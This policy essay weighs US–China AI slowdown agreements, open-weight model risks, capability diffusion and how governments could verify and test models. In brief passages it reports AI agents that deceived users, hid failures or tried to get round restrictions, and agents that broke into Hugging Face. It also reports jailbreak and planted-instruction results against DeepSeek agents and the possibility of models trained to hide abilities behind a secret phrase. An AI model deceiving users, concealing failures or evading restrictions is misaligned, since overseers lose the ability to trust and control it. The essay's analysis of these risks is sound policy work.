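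Racing ahead is also an inefficient way to widen the gap. If half of any American slowdown carries over to Chinese labs, half of any American acceleration probably does too, because Chinese labs then have better models to copy. American labs would then have to get six months ahead of where they would otherwise be to add three months to their lead. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

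Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead is supposed to be in. A higher benchmark score matters militarily only if it changes what one country can do to the other, and drones require factories, minerals and trained engineers as well as AI. He adds that a very large lead could be dangerous, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage. If that is right, the largest possible lead would not be the safest.

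### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days. He said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*, citing Reuters). He also said that the only safeguard AI needs is a strong and smart president. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instinct was right. By November Trump was talking about "joint guardrails" with China, but he hadn't proposed that the United States slow down alone.

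His slogan doesn't rule out every slowdown. If AI is a race with a single winner, a leader that slows down but stays in front still wins. The case against slowing has to rest on uncertainty, because nobody knows how large the lead is or how close the decisive moment is, and a government that misjudges either may be unable to correct the mistake. Recursive self-improvement makes this worry more reasonable, since whoever got there first might pull away quickly. But it also makes a hurried race more dangerous, since the winner might not control what it had built. Bauschard finds a similar gap in Amodei's reasoning, which treats AI as hard to control in general but assumes China could control it as a weapon.

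People who prioritize keeping the lead also disagree about how fragile it is. In May 2026 Anthropic called the democracies' lead in computing power substantial and wrote that their main task was to avoid squandering it. That view supports enforcing chip controls, and it fits poorly with the idea that a few months of extra testing would lose the race.

Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, complain that people raise China as an objection to almost every serious proposal to restrain American AI companies. They argue that democratic oversight can be an advantage, because hospitals, schools and police forces will more readily adopt a system if people can challenge its decisions. This is a good reply to someone who fears losing customers, but it doesn't apply to a secret military model, which has no customers.

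### What Beijing says about slowing down

The Chinese government objected to Amodei's essay as an attack on China. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and ruthless rivalry would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and called on all sides to work together. The state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

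In the remarks TVN24 reported, Guo didn't say whether China would slow down if the United States did. Beijing has its own fears about AI, but some of them concern American models. In an article published the day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused hostile forces of using AI to wage a propaganda war against China. He named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cybersecurity threats.

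Chinese academics had questioned Anthropic's motives before. In June the company suggested that leading labs slow down or pause, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing is a fair reason for suspicion, but shares in AI companies fell after the warnings in September, so talk of a slowdown could hurt the listing.

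Amodei's tone may also make agreement harder. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that it is unrealistic to call a country a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate, and would rather stress what both sides stand to lose. Still, Trump and Xi announced their AI dialogue less than two weeks after Amodei's essay.

Amodei's policy is a bigger obstacle than his tone. He asks China to accept limits while the United States works to keep it as far behind as possible. According to The Indian Express, he argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. China would negotiate from a weaker position, which might make it more willing to agree or might convince it that any agreement was meant to keep it weak. That timetable is also hard to reconcile with his fear of a disastrous botnet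 within 6 to 12 months.

### What the United States could do alone

The United States doesn't need China's consent to put evaluators inside its own companies or to make them test models before release. These rules reduce the true lead only slightly, and keeping a model private longer for testing gives Chinese labs less to copy. A deliberate slowdown of about six months also looks manageable. If it slowed Chinese developers by half as much, the United States would still have a lead of around four months.

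Slowing down for a year would be risky because, on the same assumptions, it would leave the United States only one month ahead, which is less than the error in any of the estimates. After two years, the United States would be five months behind. So Amodei could perhaps get the lower end of his "extra year or two" without an agreement with China, but the upper end would require either an agreement or a much larger lead than the United States has now.

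Keeping the lead also wouldn't prevent open models from gaining dangerous capabilities. If American labs slowed by six months and this delayed Chinese developers by half as long, Chinese developers would publish a model with a given hacking ability three months later. The extra three months could help defenders. But only the Chinese government can order a Chinese developer not to publish the weights, and it is more likely to do so if it has agreed with Washington on which models are too dangerous to release.

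## What can an agreement still prevent once capable weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no agreement can take away what that model can do. An agreement can still delay the next, more dangerous release and give people time to prepare for it. How much that helps depends on the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. If the rules cover only closed models, criminals and terrorists can get round them within months by downloading an open one. Rules meant to keep the most capable systems under control, or to restrain a military race, remain more effective because only a few organisations can still get the chips those systems need.

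### What publication makes permanent

Deleting a model from Hugging Face leaves other copies in place. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a UK-led review of the evidence, removing a model from the main download sites is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers.

The developer also can no longer repair copies of the model that people have downloaded. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version. Each user then decides whether to switch, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw won't. Attackers can also study an open model for as long as they like to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

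Nobody can monitor a model that runs on private machines, but a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon also takes materials and equipment, and sellers can still notice who buys them. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* is therefore a little too bleak in concluding that detecting misuse for such weapons "has gone out the window" now that strong models run on local hardware.

Removing a published model's safeguards is cheap and common. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point to thousands of versions on Hugging Face from which people have deliberately removed every guardrail. An attacker may not need to remove anything from the latest Chinese models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work in British and American tests. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that the security firm Irregular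 gave it. An agreement could require better safeguards, but they would protect a published model only until someone removed them.

A published model's abilities stay roughly where they were on release day, though they can rise. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner worries that somebody may find techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Even a developer that tests carefully before publishing can't test for methods that nobody has invented yet.

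### Old capabilities spread while new ones start at the top

Capabilities would spread even if nobody published weights, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a simple model, in which a developer invests i dollars in computing power and gets a model with performance p:

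p = f(i)

The function f depends on how much computing a dollar buys and how well training algorithms use it. Both improve over time, so f rises. Reaching a given performance then takes less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given sum buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

By their own figures, computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year. As a rough illustration, suppose the same rates applied to a language model that first cost $100 million to train.

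| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | What a $100 million budget now buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $28 million | $360 million |
| 2 | $7.9 million | $1.3 billion |
| 4 | $620,000 | $16 billion |

As costs fall, a dangerous capability eventually reaches small companies and then individuals. A large budget also buys more than it used to, so the biggest investors reach new capabilities first and may keep their lead while older capabilities spread. In practice, they have raised their spending faster than others have, which widens the gap.

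A lead in AI is less useful once performance has little room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly worth having. The same may be true of some dangerous capabilities. If a model is already good enough to help someone make a weapon, the existence of a better model makes little difference to the victims.

A group with $1 million would have to wait about three and a half years for training costs to fall enough for it to afford to train the model in the table. If the developer publishes the weights, the group needs only machines to run the model. An agreement that kept such weights private could therefore delay small groups by years, but not indefinitely. The wait would be just over a year if training costs fell sixtyfold annually, the fastest estimate in this debate.

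Toner uses the same pattern to draw a distinction that helps in judging any proposed agreement. Some policies target the frontier, meaning whichever systems are the most capable at the time. Others target a fixed capability, for example by trying to keep people from getting a model that could help a novice bring down a power grid. Reaching the frontier stays expensive, so governments have few developers to watch, but a fixed capability gets cheaper to reach every year, so the number of people to watch keeps growing.

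She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Ordinary soil contains a little uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to worry about anyone with a large enough plot of land.

### Cyber attacks: a few months' warning

Toner calls the time between a dangerous capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. If an agreement covers only closed models, the buffer is roughly the capability lag between closed and open models, which AISI put at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks.

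The measured lag would put an open equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, between August and November. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, after two extra weeks of safety testing. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. By that measure, a comparable open model arrived four months after Mythos.

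Other tests suggest that the open models were still behind. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios that each required a chain of attacks, and the model completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the scenarios weren't identical. Producing one working attack is a narrower skill than getting through a whole network, and open models seem to catch up on the narrower skill sooner.

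The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' testing institutes, found the same pattern. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws found since 2023 in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The benchmark gives credit for each stage of an attack, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, according to TechInformed, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the final stage, which the strongest comparison models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

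Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one attempt, which shows that it can succeed but not how often. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found it much more reliable than earlier open models in long attacks, though it had no confirmed successes on the firm's hardest test set.

For a criminal, the practical gap may be smaller than the gap in these scores, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test and the public versions have them on. A criminal is choosing between a weaker model that will help and a stronger one that may refuse and whose developer may be monitoring its use.

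Four to seven months is long enough for some preparations. The developer of a closed model can give the maintainers of widely used software early access to it, so that they can find and fix flaws before anyone can use an open model to exploit them. Toner would also use the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure and to plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. But a fix doesn't protect people until they install it. A browser can update itself within days, while a water company may depend on old equipment that it can't easily take out of service.

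For cyber attacks, open models weaken the case for an agreement that covers only closed models, but do not eliminate it. Such an agreement would give defenders a head start of a few months on each new capability, and they would have to use that head start every time.

### Biological attacks: why the same months are too short

The first Covid-19 vaccines received emergency approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, with enormous public funding, and making and distributing enough doses took much longer. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme behind that effort, in the position Anthropic published in July. He calls defence against an engineered virus a multi-year task in the best case. He fears that an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials.

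A longer buffer wouldn't completely solve this problem, because scientists can't make a vaccine in advance for a pathogen that an attacker hasn't chosen yet. They would have to spend the time on defences that work against many diseases. Toner suggests universal flu vaccines, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A government could tighten screening rules or buy masks within months, but it couldn't develop a new class of drugs that quickly.

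AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' answers to open-ended chemistry and biology questions with those of PhD-level experts. Models matched the experts in 2024 and have since exceeded them by up to 60%. According to AISI, they also do better at writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment has failed. These results show that models give good advice, but not that a novice who followed it could make a pathogen, since laboratory work also takes practice, equipment and luck.

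In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold. Such safeguards commonly include real-time monitoring, which a developer that publishes the weights of a similar model half a year later can't provide.

Specialised biological tools, which predict the behaviour of proteins or genes, add a separate difficulty. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the review's findings, states that 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. Such tools can also take little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a protein predictor, took about 10²⁰ operations, a tenth of the lowest compute threshold in any of the proposed treaties. A treaty that identified tools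 by their training compute would miss it.

Open models with the knowledge needed for biological attacks would defeat an agreement limited to closed models, because defenders can't finish their most important work before the buffer ends. This makes an agreement that also covers open releases more valuable. The United States and China have some basis for one. Amodei sees a shared interest in preventing biological weapons. In essays that Brookings published, American and Chinese participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue have also discussed joint action against misuse by non-state groups.

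### Does wide access help attackers or defenders?

In their July letter defending open weights, the technology companies argued that broad access to AI helps defenders. Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely and that developers should find out by testing models before release. Who is right affects how much an agreement should restrict, because if defenders gain more than attackers, withholding weights makes everyone less safe.

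The best example of open models helping defenders is the July attack on Hugging Face. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the data company Neo4j, said in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face used open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. A closed developer could have met the same need by giving Hugging Face special access. But someone has to decide who qualifies for such programmes, and they may exclude small companies or foreign hospitals.

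Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, argues that anyone can see the flaws in an open model, so anyone can fix them. This is true of flaws in the model itself, but it doesn't help much with a dangerous ability, which isn't a flaw from the user's point of view. A fix also protects only those who install it.

In cyber security, the order in which people get access to a model probably matters more than how many get it. Defenders need time to find a flaw with a new model, write a fix and send it out, while an attacker needs only one target that hasn't installed the fix. If defenders get the model several months early, they can fix flaws before attackers get it. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, both sides start at the same time, and attackers have the advantage because they have less to do.

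Pilz and colleagues add that the largest companies could keep defending afterwards, because they would have better models and enough chips to run many more copies. Toner partly agrees, but doesn't think a more advanced defending model will always be enough. Its owner may need permission to act on other people's networks, and letting the model make decisions there without human review brings new risks.

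Events in October 2026 could support either side. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a burst of critical flaws, including some in GitLab's software, that people named "Black October". He thinks this was when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also cites a report that emergency responders were under strain, which he takes as a sign that the system was working, since more people were patching the internet. Disclosed flaws are the ones that defenders can fix, so their number is weak evidence of how many other flaws attackers found first, or of whether they used an open model to do so.

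Biology looks worse for defenders than cyber security. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. It would therefore make sense for an agreement to give defenders early access in cyber security, but to set a much stronger presumption against publishing dangerous capabilities in biology.

### Loss of control and military advantage

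Toner doesn't apply her argument about adaptation to the danger that humans lose control of AI systems. She writes that people have often adapted to criminals with better tools, but nobody has experience with machines smarter and more capable than humans, so she is less confident that adaptation would work. An agreement would have to prevent the first loss of control instead of preparing for it.

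Preventing AI from permanently escaping human control is more practical because the target is the frontier. If only systems beyond today's best could do so, a person who downloads a model half a year behind the frontier doesn't have one. The first such system would probably come from one of the largest investors in AI. The United States and China together controlled nearly nine-tenths of the world's high-end AI compute in late 2025, so those two governments could reach nearly all of the places where it might be built. Toner thinks chip controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but are much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

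The accidents so far are consistent with this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI and ran on closed models. Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions, but it found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control on its own.

Open models thus leave the case for an agreement to prevent loss of control largely intact, but only for a while. If developers discovered that systems above a certain level of capability couldn't be controlled, an agreement would have to keep everyone below that fixed level, not just restrain the developers at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues warn that a joint pause is likely to work only while few developers can build the dangerous system. In the illustration above, the cost of building one falls by more than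 nine-tenths in two years, and newcomers who started from published weights could get there sooner. A pause that might need only two governments at first would need many more if it lasted.

Military advantage is relative, so a model that both armies can download gives neither a lead over the other. The lead comes from unpublished models and from having enough chips to run many copies of them. Amodei's worst case, a secret Chinese military model, would be just as dangerous if Chinese companies published nothing.

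An agreement between major powers on military AI is therefore still as worthwhile as it was before K3. Its main difficulty is secrecy, a problem that open weights don't create or solve. Armed groups and poorer states gain from free models, but stopping them is a fixed-capability problem, much like stopping criminals.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Developers could also make published models less dangerous. The most promising method is to remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this defence can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added after training. It works better for broad fields of knowledge, such as virology, than for narrow kinds of behaviour.

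Training data is hard to filter because the datasets are huge and in many languages. Filters also make mistakes, and the model may lose useful knowledge along with the harmful kind. The review's November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), still called the technical protections for open models immature overall.

A developer might also want to keep the knowledge for trusted customers. With filtering alone, it would have to train two models, which is very expensive at the frontier. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a way to get both versions from one training run. They added a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology text, the virology module always learned from it, while the shared part of the network learned from it only some of the time. The developer could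 then delete the module, which removed most of the specialised knowledge.

The researchers, who work mainly at the company AE Studio and at Anthropic, measured a model's knowledge of a subject by how well it predicted text about that subject. A score of 1 means the model did as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.6 means it did as well as that ordinary model had after 60% of its training. In a trial with children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one topic it was meant to lose, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering. The scores for lost topics are well above zero because a model can predict much of any story from general knowledge of language.

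They then trained a larger model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. It did about as well as filtering with a fifth of the training compute, because filtering needed five separate models. When only half of the data was labelled, it did better than filtering, averaging 0.60 on removed subjects against 0.85 (lower is better). That could be useful in practice, because no developer can label a frontier training set perfectly.

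Removal also became more thorough as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging for larger models. But K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. The researchers used only about half a million tokens to test whether retraining could restore the lost knowledge, and they expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of it. They also didn't test how well the method works when a developer later trains the model to follow instructions.

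Even if the method works at full size, it suits biology better than cyber security. Most customers of an open coding model wouldn't notice that it knew little virology. But finding flaws in software is part of good programming, so a developer that removed this ability might ruin the product. The researchers list such overlap between wanted and unwanted abilities as a limit on any method of this kind.

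This makes biological filtering a good candidate for an early agreement. Open developers would lose few customers, and filtering addresses the harm that the adaptation buffer does least to reduce. Some risk would remain, because a model trained without virology data might still use a paper that its user gave it.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

Staged release could lengthen the buffer. An agreement that required three months of limited access before a developer published the weights of a model with strong cyber capabilities would extend it from 4–7 months to 7–10. Defenders could use the model during those three months, which would partly address the complaint of companies in Hugging Face's position. The developer would do best to run the early stages on its own servers, since any outside group that holds the weights could leak them.

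Petropoulos and colleagues want the conditions to get stricter as models become more capable, so some weights might only ever go to verified users. Instead of delaying the release of the most dangerous models, developers would keep the weights private once tests showed that a model had passed a capability threshold. Some companies already have such rules. Meta's safety framework, for example, rules out releasing any model rated high risk, but Meta itself assigns the rating.

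In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open model in years. Before the release, it retrained the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous someone else could make it. This is the right test for an open model, whose safeguards may not last. But OpenAI then applied a weak standard, publishing the model because it seemed no more dangerous than existing models. Petropoulos and colleagues object that this compares each model with a baseline that keeps changing. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

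Comparing a new model with existing ones is a test of marginal risk. It makes sense for a single decision, because withholding one more model achieves little if the danger is already public. But if each release raises the overall risk by 5%, ten releases raise it by 63%, and every developer can truthfully say that its own release changed very little. A fixed threshold would avoid this, provided that governments agreed on it before anyone published a model above it.

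The agreement would also have to bind every developer able to reach that level. At first these would be a handful of companies, nearly all in countries whose governments already talk to one another about AI. As training costs fell, more developers would reach that level, until the threshold could no longer keep the capability from spreading. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies should work on reducing the harm a widely available capability can do. Withholding the weights for a few years could give them time for this work, if someone funds it.

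## Can anyone check that developers of open models keep to a shared standard?

Anyone can test what a published model can do, so outsiders can check some promises about these models quite easily. But the weights don't show how much computing power the developer used or whether it has a stronger, unpublished model. To check a limit on training, outsiders would need to get inside data centres, whether or not the developer publishes its models.

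### The case for starting with open models

In June 2026, Kristy Loke, who researches China's AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China. Researchers in either country can download the other's models and test them against an agreed standard, so neither government has to take the other's word for the result or place special equipment in the other's territory.

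Loke and Casper also think the two governments want similar things. Both count on open models for economic growth, and a disaster involving one could turn the public in both countries against them. Neither country can keep the models out by blocking a website. China bans Hugging Face, yet 41% of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies. Both countries have also begun to look at the risks. In 2025 China's internet regulator urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-linked think tank tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other dangers.

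Loke and Casper propose a technical working group instead of a treaty. Policy and technical experts from both countries, advised by leading developers, would meet regularly to share their main concerns and best practices. If that went well, the group could help write standards for high-risk open models, clear up misunderstandings, and later prepare talks on red lines for closed models too. They warn that either government may be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's industry.

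Such a group would cost little, and it could work on the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November. But the inspection works mainly in one direction. American officials can download Kimi K3, while Chinese officials can't download the leading American models, because those are closed. Chinese developers accept this exposure when they publish their models, but Beijing may still object to a standard that foreigners can check for China's best models and not for America's.

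### What the weights leave out

Inspection after publication comes too late to stop a dangerous release. Moonshot published Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and the US government's assessment came out on 12 December. If the testers had found that the model could help someone make a weapon, people would already have had five weeks to copy it.

Inspecting a model after its release can still help enforce a rule, because published weights are lasting evidence. The developer can't alter the copies that others hold, and anyone can repeat the test years later. This makes a breach easy to prove, although the release can't be undone. The ease of proof should deter a developer whose government punishes breaches, but not one that expects no punishment.

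Governments could test each model both before and after release. Before release, a testing institute in the developer's own country would examine the model and record a digital fingerprint of its file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After release, an institute in another country would confirm that the published file matched the fingerprint and run the same tests. A dishonest institute could still approve a dangerous model once, but the other country would probably find out within weeks. This would make it easier for countries to accept each other's results.

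UK AISI and CAISI had the least access to K3 before its weights were released, when their findings could have been most useful. Moonshot offered the model as a service on 16 July 2026, and they published their assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only selected tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability relied on a single benchmark.

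The weights also reveal little about how the model was trained. To estimate training compute, an inspector needs the number of parameters used per token and the number of training tokens, but the published model reveals only the first. Nvidia's catalogue page for K3 lists the amount of training text as undisclosed, along with how Moonshot collected and labelled the data. An inspector therefore can't tell from a copy of K3 alone whether Moonshot kept within a compute limit.

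Nobody can determine a model's abilities just by inspecting its weights. Testers have to run the model and see what it does, and a developer could train it to hide an ability until somebody types a secret phrase. Testers who have the weights can retrain the model to try to bring out hidden abilities, which customers of a closed service usually can't do.

Tests of a developer's published models cannot reveal its unpublished ones, so a developer could pass every inspection of its open models while training a stronger model for an army.

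### How the American government tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has done much of what Loke and Casper describe, though without China's cooperation. Its published evaluations of Chinese open models include these:

| Model | Published | Main comparison models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model ahead on almost every benchmark |
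| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, older DeepSeek models | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to a model 6 months older, or 4 months older on cyber tasks |
| Kimi K3 (with Britain's AISI) | July 2026 | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the leaders |

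The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks and tested much more than ability. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow hostile instructions planted in their work as agents built on leading American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates", which made the evaluation look more like a contest than a safety inspection.

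Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political hit piece. He makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the argument. He complained that CAISI had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, hadn't tested American models for American bias and had used private benchmarks that nobody else could check. His first complaint is largely fair, because CAISI included only one American open model, gpt-oss, which isn't enough to show whether DeepSeek's weak safeguards were typical of Chinese models or of open ones. The second matters for any shared standard, because the Chinese government would hardly accept a test that counts agreement with it as a defect. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) added that the tests didn't cover V3.2, which DeepSeek had released that week. That omission was hard to avoid,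 but it shows how quickly such an evaluation goes out of date.

The complaint about private benchmarks is harder to settle. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares public benchmarks to take-home tests, which are fairly easy to cheat on. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks, two of them private, and found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90% to Opus 4.6's 91% on a public set of science questions, but 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language.

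CAISI says that it chose its tests before it saw the results. This would prevent it from picking the tests on which V4 Pro happened to do badly, but it could still have picked kinds of test on which American models usually do well. If an institute kept its questions secret during the evaluation and published them afterwards, critics could check the results by running the questions on exactly the same model, because its weights are open.

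To combine the results, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

After rescaling, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 13 times as high. CAISI weighted cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning equally. That makes sense for ranking countries, which is part of CAISI's job under the AI Action Plan. But a safety standard would need to be based on whether a model had passed a particular danger threshold, and skill at school mathematics has little to do with that. V4 Pro's cyber score, the most relevant one, was estimated from only some of the tasks.

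CAISI's summaries also need checking against its figures. It described K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber. The two models tied at 40% on one cyber benchmark, but on the other K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. On price, CAISI did report a result unfavourable to American companies. In 2025 it found an American model that cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

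### One model, several results

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the clearest example of inspection without the developer's help. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. The assessment also reported results on cyber ability and safeguards, for which Z.ai had published none.

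GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks. CAISI didn't test a version with the built-in safeguards removed, and it describes its findings as a lower bound on misuse. A shared standard for open models should cover such versions too.

The standard would also have to specify the test conditions. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI didn't use a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Two weeks after K3's weights came out, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the model on its developer's service, where reasoning was switched on and a filter was in place, with the official weights on another company's machines, where there was no reasoning or filter. The audit shows that outsiders can examine an open model soon after release. But because the host, the reasoning and the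 filter all differed, it would be hard to say which of them caused any difference in behaviour. Two governments testing a model close to a threshold could easily disagree for the same reason.

They would also have to trust each other's testers. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new executive order. Senator Ted Budd wrote to ask them to let the centre publish where possible, partly because its work exposed flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The assessments of GLM-5.2 and K3 still appeared in July. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre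 had stopped publishing its research and that, according to two former officials, its staff now reported informally to a White House office.

CAISI's budget is 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the government nor the developers are legally required to listen to it. The administration has also refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing of new models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Chinese officials who doubt an American finding about K3 can repeat the public tests on their own copy, but for a closed American model they would have to trust a secret process run by a rival government.

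### What a limit on training would need

To check a cap on training, inspectors would have to find the chips and then establish what they were being used for. For the first step, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes an inventory in which each country would tell an international organisation where its advanced AI chips were, give every chip a unique identifier and keep the list up to date. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips in undeclared places. The checks could still work if they missed a few, because a frontier training run needs thousands.

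No international body keeps an inventory of AI chips today. For new chips, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspecting the factories and recording what they produce. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, expect intelligence agencies to look for them by combining sales records, data on power consumption and tips from insiders.

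Physical inspection of data centres is the verification method closest to being ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that goes in and out as highly feasible in less than two years, and cites the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent. Data centres already have fences and security cameras, but foreign inspectors would probably install their own cameras and point them at the chips to check that nobody added, removed or modified any.

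Inspectors would need to know whether a chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions, which a camera can't show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers several ways to find out, including network taps, power sensors and repeating part of the work. A network tap records the traffic between chips, which could help identify training because chips training a large model together have to exchange results constantly. To repeat part of the work, inspectors would pick a random piece of the operator's training records, run the same computation on a machine they trusted and check whether the results matched. But chips don't always produce identical numbers when they repeat a computation, and developers won't want inspectors to see their code and data. These methods are still being researched, as are tamper-resistant chips that could report their own use.

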